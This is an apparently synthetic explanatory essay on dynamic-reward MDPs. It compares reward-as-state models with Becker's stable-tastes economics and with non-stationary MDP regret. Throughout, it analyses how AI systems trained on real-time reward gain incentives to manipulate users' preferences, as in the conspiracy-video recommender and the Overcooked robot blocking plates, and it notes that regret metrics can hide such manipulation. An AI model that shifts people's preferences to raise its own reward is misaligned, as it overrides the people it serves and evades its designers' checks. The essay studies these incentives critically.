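# Reward functions that the agent can change: how reward-as-state models differ from non-stationary, multi-objective, constrained and time-inconsistent decision processes

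## What does it mean to make a person's reward function part of the state?

A reward-as-state model treats what a person wants as one more variable in the world, which an AI system's actions can change. Designers often state a system's goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the system might bring about. If the system serves a person, the numbers represent what that person wants. The usual practice in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to, is to learn one such function and then train the system to collect as much reward as it can. But what people want changes, and the system causes some of the change. A video service affects what its viewers like to watch, and a chatbot that someone consults every evening may affect more of that person's preferences.

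*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) introduced the best-known version, the Dynamic Reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). In the paper's opening example, Alice wants to protect her health, so she tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. The DR-MDP is a notation for writing down exactly each possible answer to which Alice the assistant should obey, and for working out what an assistant built on that answer would do, including how it would affect her. It does not settle which answer is right.

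### The ordinary model

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of sequential decision-making. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. T gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the numerical reward for that transition. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) notes that assigning a number to each transition is also the common way to represent preferences in automated decision-making.

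A policy π is a rule for picking an action in any state the agent may meet, and the horizon H is the number of steps that count. A policy is optimal if no other has a higher expected total:

E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ]

The E is an average over the randomness in the transitions. Many versions of the model add a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, and multiply the reward by it once for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a paper on training from human feedback, uses a discount factor. Carroll and colleagues leave discounting out and weight all H steps equally.

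A standard MDP has only one reward function, R. It gives a transition the same reward at the first step and at the fiftieth, and the model doesn't represent who is assigning the reward or when. Several older models relax some of these assumptions. In a non-stationary MDP, the rewards or transition probabilities change over time. A multi-objective MDP assigns several rewards to each step, while a constrained MDP has one reward to maximise and limits on other quantities. In a time-inconsistent model, a plan that is best now will not be best by the planner's own standard later, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

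### Adding the person

A DR-MDP is a tuple (S, Θ, A, T, R_θ), where S and A are the same as in an MDP. Θ is a set of reward parameters, and the parameter θ at a given step represents the person's cognitive state at that step. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state and the next θ, given the current state, the current θ and the agent's action. An action can therefore change the person's cognitive state as well as the state of the world. Instead of a single reward function, a DR-MDP has one reward function R_θ for each θ.

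Each R_θ in the family assigns a reward to every transition, including transitions that would happen while the person holds some other θ. For example, someone who has just resolved to give up smoking has a view today about being offered a cigarette next month, when the resolve may have gone. Next month, the same person will also have a view about that offer, perhaps the opposite one. The model includes both rewards, but the tuple doesn't specify which one to use.

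So, unlike in an MDP, the tuple and a horizon do not determine what an optimal policy is. The designer also has to add a rule for scoring whole histories of states, reward parameters and actions. Carroll and colleagues write this rule as U(ξ), where ξ is the history, and treat the choice of U as a moral decision about which of the person's selves should count. Once U is chosen, the problem can be rewritten as an ordinary MDP with a larger state. Carroll and colleagues assume that the reward functions and the way θ changes are known, though in practice nobody knows them. They also restrict Θ to parameters that some policy could bring about, which excludes idealised selves, such as the person with full information and endless patience.

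### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the paper's main example, Bob's θ is either "natural" or "influenced", the latter meaning that he is a conspiracy theorist. At every step an AI system either does nothing or exposes Bob to conspiracy theories, which one can picture as videos in a feed. Whatever state he was in before, exposure makes him influenced at the next step, and doing nothing makes him natural. The outside world has a single state, so only θ changes. Bob starts out natural, and his ratings are as follows.

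| | System does nothing | System shows the videos |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's rating | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's rating | −100 | 100 |
| Bob at the next step | natural | influenced |

Natural Bob assigns a reward of −100 to a video on any day, even a day when he would be a conspiracy theorist and enjoy it. Influenced Bob wants the videos to keep coming even if he stops believing in them.

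Always doing nothing is the best policy by natural Bob's ratings, and always showing videos is the best by influenced Bob's. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when, as here, no single policy is optimal under all the reward functions the person could come to hold. Ambiguity depends on the reward values as well as on how Bob can be influenced. If influenced Bob were miserable and gave −100 to everything, all policies would tie by his ratings, and doing nothing would be among the best for both Bobs. The ambiguity would then disappear, though the two would still rate doing nothing very differently.

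Two ways of choosing U come up throughout the discussion of these models. Real-time reward rates each step by the reward function the person holds at that step:

R_{θ₀}(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_{θ₁}(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_{θ_{H−1}}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

Initial reward uses R_{θ₀}, the reward function the person has at the start, for every term. Both initial and real-time reward have some appeal. Real-time reward adds up the person's satisfaction as they experience it. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time comes close to this, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Initial reward resembles a procedure in which engineers learn what someone wants, then train a system to deliver it.

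Over a horizon of three steps, showing videos throughout scores 100 in total under real-time reward. The first video reaches natural Bob and scores −100, but it also converts him, so the next two score 100 each. Doing nothing throughout scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, and the six sequences that mix the two actions each score 10 or less, so showing videos throughout scores highest. Under initial reward, doing nothing throughout scores highest instead, because natural Bob rates all three steps.

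| Policy over three steps | Real-time reward | Initial reward (natural Bob rates every step) | Influenced Bob rates every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 30 | 30 | −300 |
| Always show videos | 100 | −300 | 300 |

Over H steps, constant influence yields a total real-time reward of 100H − 200, and inaction yields 10H. Inaction is better at two steps (20 versus 0), but influence is better from three steps on, and at ten steps it yields 800 versus 100. An appendix table in the paper lists influence as optimal at every horizon in Bob's case. If the table refers to real-time reward, that entry is a mistake, and the main text gives the correct threshold.

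A defender of real-time reward may feel that the payoffs are rigged, and that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad, natural Bob should have given it something worse than −100. For inaction to win over a horizon of H steps, his penalty for the first video would have to exceed 90H − 100, which is 170 at three steps and 800 at ten. Carroll and colleagues answer that this amounts to strategic voting. Natural Bob would be inflating his number to beat influenced Bob, who could inflate his own in return, and the two could continue indefinitely. They add that summing the rewards assumes a common scale on which −100 from one Bob cancels 100 from the other, and that philosophers and economists dispute whether such a scale exists. A simpler reply is that natural Bob's objection already grows with the horizon, since in the table he gives −100 to every video and therefore −300 to three. Real-time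 reward keeps the first of those ratings and replaces the other two with influenced Bob's.

### When does a system influence someone?

Carroll and colleagues judge whether the system changed Bob by comparing against the policy that always does nothing. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over sequences of θ under this policy. For Bob, it is a single certain sequence: natural, natural, natural. A policy influences the reward if it leads to a different distribution. Showing videos at every step does this, because it produces the sequence natural, influenced, influenced. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the reward. Real-time reward creates one over three steps, because its only optimal policy is to show videos throughout. It does not create one over two steps, and initial reward does not create one at any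 horizon if Bob starts out natural.

Bob's reward function can change even in his "natural" evolution. If Bob were influenced at the start, his natural evolution would be influenced, natural, natural, because he recovers when left alone. The initial reward objective would then use the conspiracy theorist's ratings, which favour constant videos by 300 to −300, and so would keep Bob influenced. This effect is called reward lock-in.

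Carroll and colleagues point out that their definition of "incentive" also covers side effects. For example, an objective might reward a system purely for acting at random, without any reference to Bob. A system that tossed a coin at each step would still leave Bob influenced about half the time, so the objective counts as creating an influence incentive. Earlier definitions, such as that of Everitt and colleagues, require that the agent could gain by controlling the variable, and the coin-tossing system could not. The wider definition is more useful to someone worried about what happens to Bob, but it doesn't identify what the system is aiming at.

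A harder problem is defining "doing nothing" for a real product, since a video service has to show some videos. An earlier paper by Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), used as its baseline how users' preferences would change under random recommendations, and called these changes "natural preference shifts". This is one of several defensible baselines, and the same policy could count as more or less influential under another.

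### What belongs in θ

Carroll and colleagues let θ include anything inside the person that affects how they rate a transition, including beliefs, emotions and appetite as well as values and tastes. They define θ this broadly because reward functions come from reward-learning methods, which fit a function to a person's ratings, comparisons or demonstrations. So they define R_θ, informally, as whatever the best available reward-learning method would output if engineers used it now to learn how this person would rate every possible transition. If engineers applied the method to the same person 80 years apart, the two outputs would almost certainly differ.

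Such methods do not separate what people value from the other things that shape their behaviour. They might infer that people like clickbait because they click on it, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. The same problem occurs on a small scale in the feedback used to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on that training method, notes that a person's preferences can shift while they label a long series of examples, although the method treats the labels as independent.

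One objection is that a change of mood or belief is not a change of values. For example, a man who declines a second breakfast because he has just eaten does not value breakfast any less. Carroll and colleagues, who give this example, mostly agree, and say it would be strange to call something a reward change if only the person's beliefs about the world had changed. But one of their own cases is borderline. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Once she is energised, she approves of the nudges she did not want before. Her case has the same payoffs as Bob's, but many people would call her change a change of mood.

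The objection has a long tradition. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues point out in *Preference Change* that most models of rational action let preferences change only when beliefs do, and they propose an alternative. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) is a recent model in the older tradition. In it, a person acts under one fixed reward function that they do not yet know and are discovering by trial, while an observer tries to infer it from what they do. A film-goer's choices in such a model may vary for months with no change in what they would enjoy. If every apparent change in preference were of this kind, θ would be unnecessary, because the later self would only know more and a designer could defer to it.

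*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, separates learning from value change, in which someone with all the relevant information comes to want different things through drift, an act of will or a transformation of the self. Neither the old wants nor the new ones are better informed. Real data are not labeled as learning or value change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) deals with people whose moral preferences shifted over time, and argues that an AI should follow some of these shifts and perhaps ignore others. Later answers deserve more weight if a participant was still forming a view, but may deserve less if the participant had stopped weighing all the information presented.

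Carroll and colleagues consider two ways to obtain a person's true reward function, free of moods and errors, and argue that neither is feasible. The learning method would have to correct for every bias in the feedback, but they cite earlier results that human biases cannot be learned in general. Alternatively, the person would have to give feedback in a state of mind free of bias, which nobody is ever in. Engineers can therefore obtain only a reward function that at least appears to change. This is a practical defence of treating reward as changeable, and they accept its drawback, which is that what counts as a reward change depends on the learning method. For example, a method that could detect a full stomach would register fewer changes in the same person.

 

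Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the DR-MDP and split θ into parts. Their model tracks a person's beliefs about the world separately from their preferences, and divides the preferences into layers: short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and values. The evidence they cite for the layers includes research showing that people give too much weight to immediate gratification even when it conflicts with their longer-term goals. They also cite studies showing that preferences change with the situation, with hunger and arousal reliably altering how impatient people are and how they judge risk. With this division, one can say that a system changed a person's beliefs but not their values. But Kanwal and Tran also note that preferences and beliefs are both hidden, that a system must infer them from behaviour, feedback and language, and that each may depend on the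 other, so the measurement problem that led Carroll and colleagues to combine everything in θ remains.

The four payoffs in Bob's case are consistent with either a change in his beliefs or a change in his values. Perhaps he always wanted to be told the truth, and the videos have persuaded him that conspiracy theorists are telling it. Then his values have not changed, and the designer could rate every step as Bob would if his beliefs were correct, an option Carroll and colleagues mention. That would remove influenced Bob's 100 from the sum, and much of the ambiguity with it. Or perhaps he has found friends among the believers and now cares more about belonging to their group than about being right. Then correcting his beliefs would not restore natural Bob's values, and the designer would again have to choose between the two sets of ratings.

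## Is this only an ordinary MDP with a larger state?

Once a designer chooses one of Bob's two sets of ratings, or a way to combine them, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. Carroll and colleagues prove this, and a sceptic could use the result against their model. If every DR-MDP with a chosen objective is an MDP with a larger state, then θ is one more variable for the agent to track, like the charge in a robot's battery, and researchers did not need a new model. Two economists made much the same argument about human tastes in 1977.

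### Turning a DR-MDP into an MDP

By the theorem, for any objective U that scores complete histories, there is an ordinary MDP whose optimal policies are exactly those that maximise expected U in the DR-MDP.

The new MDP's state at step t is the whole history so far, (s₀, θ₀, a₀, …, s_t, θ_t). Each action and the next s and θ are added to the history, with the same transition probabilities as in the DR-MDP. The reward is 0 at every step except the last, when the agent receives U(ξ) for the history ξ. The length of the history determines whether a step is the last. Each history has the same score in both models, and a given policy produces it with the same probability in both, so the same policies are optimal.

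With Bob and a horizon of three steps, the agent can face seven records when it acts: one at the start, two after its first action and four after its second. There are eight complete histories, and U assigns a number to each. With a horizon of twenty steps, there are more than a million complete histories. Using records as states would be computationally inefficient, but the theorem only concerns whether an equivalent MDP exists.

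Real-time reward needs far less memory. The state can be the pair (s, θ), and the reward at each step is R_θ(s, a, s′) for the current θ, so Bob's MDP has two states. For initial reward, the state must also include θ₀, unless it is always the same. Under the objective called final reward, the designer rates every step by the reward function the person ends up with. The agent then has to keep a running total under each reward function, because it doesn't know until the end which total will count. Carroll and colleagues work out only the real-time case and leave open which other objectives can do without the full history.

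So the sceptic is right that a DR-MDP with a chosen U can represent nothing that an MDP cannot, and any MDP is already a DR-MDP with a single θ. But the construction takes U as an input and works equally well whether U is good or bad. To show that θ is unnecessary, the sceptic also needs a reason to think that U is easy to choose or that there is no choice to make.

### Stable tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977) offered economists such a reason in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. The title is the old Latin advice not to argue about tastes. On their reading, nobody argues about tastes, just as nobody argues about the Rocky Mountains, because both stay the same from year to year and are the same for everyone. People usually take the advice to mean that tastes differ and reasoning can't change them. Stigler and Becker concluded that economists should explain changes in behaviour by changes in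 prices or incomes, not by changes in the utility function.

Stigler and Becker needed a broad notion of price to make this work. In their model, households combine market goods with time and skill to produce the things they ultimately want, which the model calls commodities. Music appreciation is one such commodity. A person produces an amount M of it from hours of listening and "music capital", a skill that grows with education and past listening. Its shadow price is the cost of producing one more unit. As people listen more, each hour yields more appreciation, so the shadow price falls and they consume more of it. An observer would say they have developed a taste for music, but their utility function has not changed.

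Heroin works the opposite way. The commodity is euphoria, and past use reduces the capital that produces it, so each unit of euphoria takes more heroin than before. If the user's demand for euphoria doesn't fall much when its price rises, heroin use grows while euphoria declines.

Their treatment of advertising comes closest to Bob's videos. In the simplest case, a household that buys x units of a product gets Z = g(A)·x units of a commodity, where A is the amount of advertising and g(A) is how much of the commodity the household believes each unit of the product provides. Suppose a necklace costs $100 and the buyer thinks it provides two units of social prestige, so prestige costs $50 a unit. If advertising persuades the buyer that the necklace provides four units, the price of prestige drops to $25 a unit, but the buyer wants prestige exactly as much as before. Stigler and Becker allow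 the belief to be false, so a misleading advertisement lowers the price just as an accurate one does. That may do no harm in a theory of what people buy, but an AI system that took the resulting utility as its reward could get more reward by misleading people.

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, turned the heroin argument into a full model of choice over a lifetime. At each moment a person gets utility u(y, c, S), where c is consumption of the addictive good, y is everything else and S is a stock that represents past consumption of c. Leaving out spending to change the stock directly, S grows with consumption and fades at a rate δ:

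dS/dt = c − δS

The person chooses a plan to maximise lifetime utility, discounted at a rate σ, within their budget. Becker and Murphy use "rational" to mean only that the plan is consistent, so someone who gives almost no weight to the future still counts as rational.

In this model a person is potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now would lead them to consume more later. Past consumption has two opposing effects on this. It raises the benefit of another cigarette, but it can also raise the full cost, because the person foresees what a still larger stock will do to them. Addiction occurs when the first effect is stronger. Near a steady level of consumption, the condition is

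(σ + 2δ)·α_cS > −α_SS

where α_cS measures how much the stock increases the value of consuming more and α_SS, which is negative, measures how quickly an additional unit of stock becomes less valuable or more harmful. Impatience makes addiction more likely, since σ is on the left. When the effect is strong enough, the steady level is unstable, and a small push can send someone either into growing use or down to abstention. One fixed function u accounts for all of this.

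*Accounting for Tastes* (Becker, 1996) later added a second stock for social influences. With both stocks, we can describe Bob as someone who has always wanted to understand the world and to have friends. After he has watched enough videos and spent enough time among believers, another video gives him more of both. A single function R(θ, a), with θ as his capital, reproduces all four of his ratings.

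Becker and Murphy's consumer in effect maximises a discounted version of real-time reward. In the plan, each year of smoking has the value that the smoker will give it that year, when their stock S is high. This is reasonable if one person has one utility function, because the non-smoker who makes the plan accepts that valuation as their own. Natural Bob, however, doesn't accept influenced Bob's valuation of the videos. An AI system that plans by maximising the same kind of sum uses that valuation whether or not natural Bob accepts it.

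### What the critics objected to

Stigler and Becker conceded that nobody could prove their thesis directly, and asked readers to judge it by how much behaviour it explained. The thesis is partly a matter of definition, because whenever someone's choices change, a theorist can either say that the utility function changed or add an argument to the function for some quantity that changed at the same time, assuming a hidden one if none is visible. The reduction theorem relies on the same freedom, with the whole history as the extra argument.

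Robert Pollak, an economist who long criticised Becker's work, began with the idea that households produce commodities at shadow prices. A shadow price should explain a difference in behaviour without appealing to tastes. But if listening to music today also builds skill for tomorrow, the price of today's listening depends on how much the person will listen later, which depends on what they like. Becker and Murphy acknowledge part of this when they write that the full price of an addictive good both helps to determine the best plan and depends on it. The calculation is still sound, but this kind of "price" already reflects the person's tastes.

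Pollak's alternative was to let tastes change within the model. Becker and Murphy cite his work on habits, and *Toward a More General Economic Model of Fertility Determination* (Easterlin, Pollak and Wachter, 1980) takes the same approach to how many children couples have. When tastes can change, it is harder to say whether a policy leaves people better off, because the answer may depend on whether the economist uses their tastes from before or after the policy. Stable tastes avoid this choice. Pollak's *Endogenous tastes in demand and welfare analysis* (1978) covers welfare as well as demand.

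Jon Elster, who reviewed *Accounting for Tastes* in *More than Enough* (1997), has argued in several writings that Becker's framework treats preferences incoherently. He also objects that it doesn't fit the many addicts who are ambivalent and wish they had more self-control. Skog's *Rationality, Irrationality, and Addiction* (2012) begins its discussion of Becker and Murphy with the same observation, that addicts often say they would like to stop and then carry on. Becker and Murphy's addict may regret having a large stock S and may plan to quit. But because the plan is consistent, the addict expects to follow it, and so has no reason to pay for a drug like disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, to keep a later self from drinking.

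This argument doesn't assume that addicts are helpless. Elster and Skog's *Getting hooked* (1999) holds that addicts make choices and respond to incentives, but rejects Becker's claim that addiction results from rational choice. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* found that earlier support for Becker and Murphy's main prediction, that people respond today to future prices, was very fragile. Its own test used cigarette taxes that US states had enacted but not yet brought into effect, and found strong evidence that smoking fell before the taxes began. So smokers do look ahead, which supports Becker and Murphy's model. But this doesn't show that one utility function represents the smoker's preferences at every age, since someone who feared their later self's choices would also look ahead.

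The two views lead to different policies. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* points out that in Becker and Murphy's model, a government should regulate an addictive good only because of the harm its users do to others. Stigler and Becker had already concluded that a heroin user who foresees the consequences is better off than if someone had prevented the use. Yuengert (1999) added a divided self to the same framework and found a reason to limit access that the single-self model lacks. People in Yuengert's model may also choose to put some of their own money out of reach for a while. Both versions include a stock of past consumption, but they differ in how many points of view the modeller gives the person, and adding the stock to the state doesn't determine that number.

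### Putting θ into the reward function

Carroll and colleagues reply to the sceptic similarly. They consider a designer who replaces the family of reward functions with a single reward R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′) and puts θ into the state. This is a factored MDP, meaning an MDP whose state consists of several variables. They ask what reward the designer would assign to a step that takes the person from θ to θ′, if the person would rate that step differently at θ than at θ′.

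The obvious choice is to rate each step by the self who is present when it begins. A designer who does this has adopted real-time reward, perhaps without noticing the alternative. But there is no reason in the factored MDP to ignore θ′, the self at the end of the step. Rating each step by that self would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist even over a single step, because influenced Bob would rate the first video.

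It's easy to make this choice by accident. In one of the paper's examples, adapted from the cooking game Overcooked, a robot and a person make soup together. The person gets the points scored plus a small bonus for doing the job they prefer, which is θ for each onion they put in a pot and 1 − θ for each plate they deliver. Doing a job makes them like it more, so each onion moves θ halfway to 1 and each plate moves it halfway to 0. A programmer trying to describe the person's enjoyment would naturally put θ in the state and write this bonus into the reward. But each soup takes three onions and only one plate, so the bonus per soup can be 3 for someone who loves onions and at most 1 for someone who loves plates. If the person starts out caring only about plates, the robot can gain by blocking the plates until they give up and start on the onions, which shifts their preference toward onions.

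The designer could instead leave R open until someone decides whose rating should count. The factored MDP is then in the same position as a DR-MDP without a U, and Carroll and colleagues claim only that the DR-MDP has better notation for making that decision. With R_θ, the designer can write down what natural Bob thinks of a video that reaches him when he is influenced. In the factored MDP, the agent collects the reward for "natural Bob, video" only if Bob is natural when the video reaches him. The four numbers can be identical in the two models, but in the DR-MDP each applies to more situations.

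### An influence that both selves reject

The difference matters most in an example from the paper's appendix where the person's two selves agree. The example has one external state, and the system can either influence the person or do nothing. If it influences them, they have the second reward function at the next step; otherwise they have the first.

| | System does nothing | System influences |
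|---|---|---|
| First self's rating | 5 | 0 |
| Second self's rating | 25 | 20 |

Each self rates inaction 5 points above influence at every step, whichever self is present. Always doing nothing is therefore optimal under both reward functions, so the DR-MDP is normatively unambiguous. Starting from the first self, three plans over three steps compare as follows.

| Plan | Real-time reward | First self rates every step | Second self rates every step |
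|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction, inaction, inaction | 15 | 15 | 75 |
| Influence, influence, inaction | 45 | 5 | 65 |
| Influence, influence, influence | 40 | 0 | 60 |

The middle plan has the highest real-time reward, with 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Influencing the person lowers the reward by 5 points at that step and raises it by 20 at the next, because the second self rates everything higher. Influence at the last step brings no later gain. Over any horizon longer than one step, the best plan under real-time reward is therefore to influence the person at every step except the last, even though every self the person could become would object.

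The same numbers could also describe an ordinary MDP about a daily pill. Suppose a patient who takes the pill today will be well tomorrow, and one who skips it will be ill. Being well is worth 20 points a day, and the nausea from the pill takes away 5. An ill patient gets 5 points without the pill and 0 with it, while a well patient gets 25 without it and 20 with it. For a patient who starts ill, the best three-day plan is to take the pill twice and skip it on the last day, which earns 45 points, compared with 15 for never taking it. Nobody would object to this plan, because the patient wants to be well whether they are ill or well today, and so the total reflects their own preferences on all three days.

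In the DR-MDP, the first self values the corresponding plan at 5 and inaction at 15, and places no value on being the second self. An engineer couldn't tell from the factored MDP alone, with its four rewards and its transitions, whether it described the pill or the unwanted influence. If the economists are right about a particular person, the case is like the pill and the engineer needs only a single function. But the sceptic has to show this for each application, and the reduction theorem doesn't show it, because it holds in both cases.

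The DR-MDP also has a gap. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the rating that someone at θ gives a transition in the outside world, but it has no argument for the θ that the person holds when that transition happens. So it can't directly represent a man who hates the videos now but thinks that, if he ever became a believer, he might as well enjoy them. A designer could get around this by copying θ into s. Carroll and colleagues list a related limitation. People in their model can't directly rate a change in their reward function, and can only express approval of it by giving a high rating to the actions that bring it about.

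### Can a designer add up the rewards of different selves?

The 45 in the example depends on treating 20 points from the second self as worth more than 5 from the first. If we subtract 20 from both of the second self's ratings, that self still prefers inaction by 5 points and ranks all plans of a given length as before. But the two reward functions are now the same, and real-time reward selects inaction throughout. In general, if each of the second self's ratings is k points higher than the first's, real-time reward selects influence when k is more than 5. Neither self's preferences between plans contain any information about k.

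Common methods of reward learning don't supply it either. The most widely used model of human feedback is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers an option worth R₁ to one worth R₂ is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Adding 20 to both rewards leaves the ranking unchanged. If engineers fitted the model separately to each self's comparisons, the gap between the resulting functions would come from the convention they used to fix the zero point. Asking for scores instead of comparisons would also produce a gap, but it would be meaningful only if the person used the scale the same way in both states of mind. Multiplying all of one self's ratings by a positive constant also preserves that self's rankings but changes the sum, so the designer has to choose a weight for each self as well.

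Carroll and colleagues describe two assumptions behind real-time reward. The first is that a person's good over time is the sum of separate moments. Philosophers of well-being dispute this, since a sum ignores whether a life gets better or worse. Carroll and colleagues accept the assumption for their own objectives, all of which use sums of rewards. It is also fairly easy to drop, because the construction with the full history in the state gives a single reward at the end, which can depend on the order of events. The second assumption is that the ratings of different selves are on a common scale, and Carroll and colleagues try to stay neutral about it. Enlarging the state doesn't help with this assumption, because someone still has to decide how much each self's rating contributes to U.

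Even with a common scale, the selves would have to report their ratings honestly, and the two Bobs have reason to vote strategically. In the example where the selves agree, they would not be competing, but honest reports would still lead to an outcome neither wants. If the second self reported 16 points less for everything, giving 9 to inaction and 4 to influence, then an influence would lose 5 points and gain only 4. The system would leave the person alone, as both selves want. With honest reports, the system overrules the second self because that self is so content.

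A defender of real-time reward can say that the system should overrule a person's current preferences. Imagine someone with depression who finds therapy sessions tiring. While ill, they rate a day at 5 if nobody bothers them and 0 if they have a session. Once recovered, they rate the same days at 25 and 20, and they still don't enjoy the sessions. If these numbers measure how well the person's life is going, then leaving them alone for the sake of 5 points a day looks like neglect. Carroll and colleagues concede that their example can be read this way, as a reason to doubt that agreement between the ill and recovered selves settles what to do. They still side with the person's autonomy. They argue that if someone thinks the change is worth having, their ratings should already reflect that, so a patient who hoped to recover would rate a day with a session above 0.

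That is a good answer for patients who know what recovery would be like. Someone who has been depressed for years may not believe they could feel better, in which case their rating of 0 rests on a mistake about the future. A designer then has grounds to correct the rating, as with a Bob who had merely been misinformed. But another patient might know exactly how they would feel after treatment and still refuse it, and real-time reward would still favor the sessions.

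## What does a non-stationary MDP miss when the agent causes the change?

In a non-stationary MDP, the same action in the same state can earn a different reward from one step to the next, and a good agent keeps up with the changes. A designer who noticed that viewers' tastes shift might well try this existing model before adopting a new one. But its usual performance measures take the changes as given, and in Bob's case the system may have caused them.

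### Rewards that depend on the date

Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, replace the single reward and transition functions with a sequence of each. For each step t, r_t(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s, and p_t(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next. The agent knows neither sequence in advance and sees only the reward and next state that follow its own action. Its actions affect which state it is in, but r_t and p_t vary "independently of the policy". Such change is exogenous, meaning that it follows the same course whatever the agent does, while change that depends on the agent's actions, like Bob's conversion, is endogenous. Exogeneity is a fair assumption for some of the applications that Cheung and colleagues list, such as bidding in advertising auctions, where one bidder may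 hardly affect the market. It is less safe for another, modelling consumer choice.

If rewards could change without limit, past experience would be useless and no agent could learn. Researchers therefore cap the total amount of change with a variation budget. For rewards over H steps, it is

B_r = Σ_{t=1}^{H−1} max_{s,a} | r_{t+1}(s, a) − r_t(s, a) |

The largest change in any one reward at each step counts toward the budget, so a single jump can use as much of it as a long drift. A second budget, B_p, covers changes in the transition probabilities in the same way.

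Dynamic regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best it could have done at each moment:

Σ_{t=1}^{H} ( ρ*_t − E[ r_t(s_t, a_t) ] )

Here ρ*_t is the best long-run average reward the agent could get if the rewards and transitions of step t lasted forever. When there is only one state, it is the reward of the best action at step t. An older measure, static regret, compares the agent with the single policy that would have done best over the whole period. In *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments*, Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020) prefer dynamic regret for changing environments, because even the best fixed policy may do badly there, and beating it would be little evidence that the agent did well.

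### Forgetting and optimism

An agent in a changing world has to discount what it learned long ago. It can estimate rewards and transitions from only its latest W observations (a sliding window), or restart its estimates from scratch at regular intervals. Touati and Vincent (2020), in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, use a smoother method, giving each observation a weight that shrinks exponentially with age. A short memory makes the estimates noisy and a long one makes them out of date, so the best length depends on how fast the world changes.

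The agent also has to detect when an action it stopped taking has become a good one. Most algorithms handle this with optimism, which means valuing each action at the top of the range that the data allow. This favours actions the agent has rarely tried. As old observations expire, the range for a neglected action widens again, and eventually the agent retries it.

Cheung and colleagues found that simply adding a sliding window to a standard optimistic algorithm can fail when there are several states. Observations from different moments can combine into an estimated world in which some states look far harder to reach than they ever were. Their remedy is extra optimism, which widens the range of transition probabilities that the agent considers possible. If the agent knows the two budgets, its dynamic regret is then at most of the order

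D · (B_r + B_p)^{1/4} · |S|^{2/3} · |A|^{1/2} · H^{3/4}

leaving out logarithmic factors. |S| is the number of states and |A| the average number of actions in each. D is the diameter, the expected number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. Dividing by H shows that the bound on average regret per step is proportional to ((B_r + B_p)/H)^{1/4}. If the total amount of change stays the same, an agent that runs sixteen times as long has half the average regret. If the world keeps changing at a steady rate, the budgets grow along with H and the bound on the average doesn't shrink. A second algorithm in the same paper achieves this bound without knowing the budgets.

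The theory is still somewhat unsettled. Touati and Vincent found errors in earlier proofs about forgetting old data in one-step problems. In their corrected version, the same amount of drift adds more to the regret bound.

### Bob's regret

To put Bob into this model, we can leave θ out of the state and treat the reward functions he actually had as the sequence r_t. If the system always does nothing, Bob stays natural, inaction is the best action at every step, and dynamic regret is 0. If the system always shows videos, it earns −100 at the first step, when inaction would have earned 10, so its regret is 110. From the second step on, Bob is influenced and showing a video is the best action by his ratings, so the system adds no further regret. The total stays at 110 for any horizon, which averages 11 per step over ten steps and 0.11 per step over a thousand.

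The variation budget is small too. Bob's reward function changes once, and his rating of the videos changes most, rising by 200. Cheung and colleagues require rewards between 0 and 1, so we add 100 to each of Bob's ratings and divide by 200. Converting him then gives a regret of 0.55 and a variation budget of 1. Over 10,000 steps, the factor H^{3/4} in their bound is 1,000. An agent could stay well within the bound whether it left Bob alone or converted him on the first day.

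A system that minimised regret exactly would leave Bob alone, because inaction has the lower regret. But engineers usually train systems to maximise reward. Cheung and colleagues treat the two goals as equivalent, which is correct under exogenous change, because total reward equals the benchmark minus the regret and the agent can't change the benchmark. Bob's system can change the benchmark by influencing him. Over three steps, inaction has a benchmark of 30 and a regret of 0, for a reward of 30. Constant influence has a benchmark of 10 + 100 + 100 = 210 and a regret of 110, for a reward of 100. A system trained on reward would therefore convert Bob. Engineers who then checked its average regret over a long run would find it close to zero.

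Dynamic regret does penalise acting against Bob's current wishes. A system that alternated between showing a video and showing nothing would always do what Bob disliked that day, with regrets of 110, 200, 110, 200 and so on, so its average regret would not approach zero. From the second step on, static regret doesn't distinguish the two constant policies, since each is the best fixed policy for the reward functions it produced.

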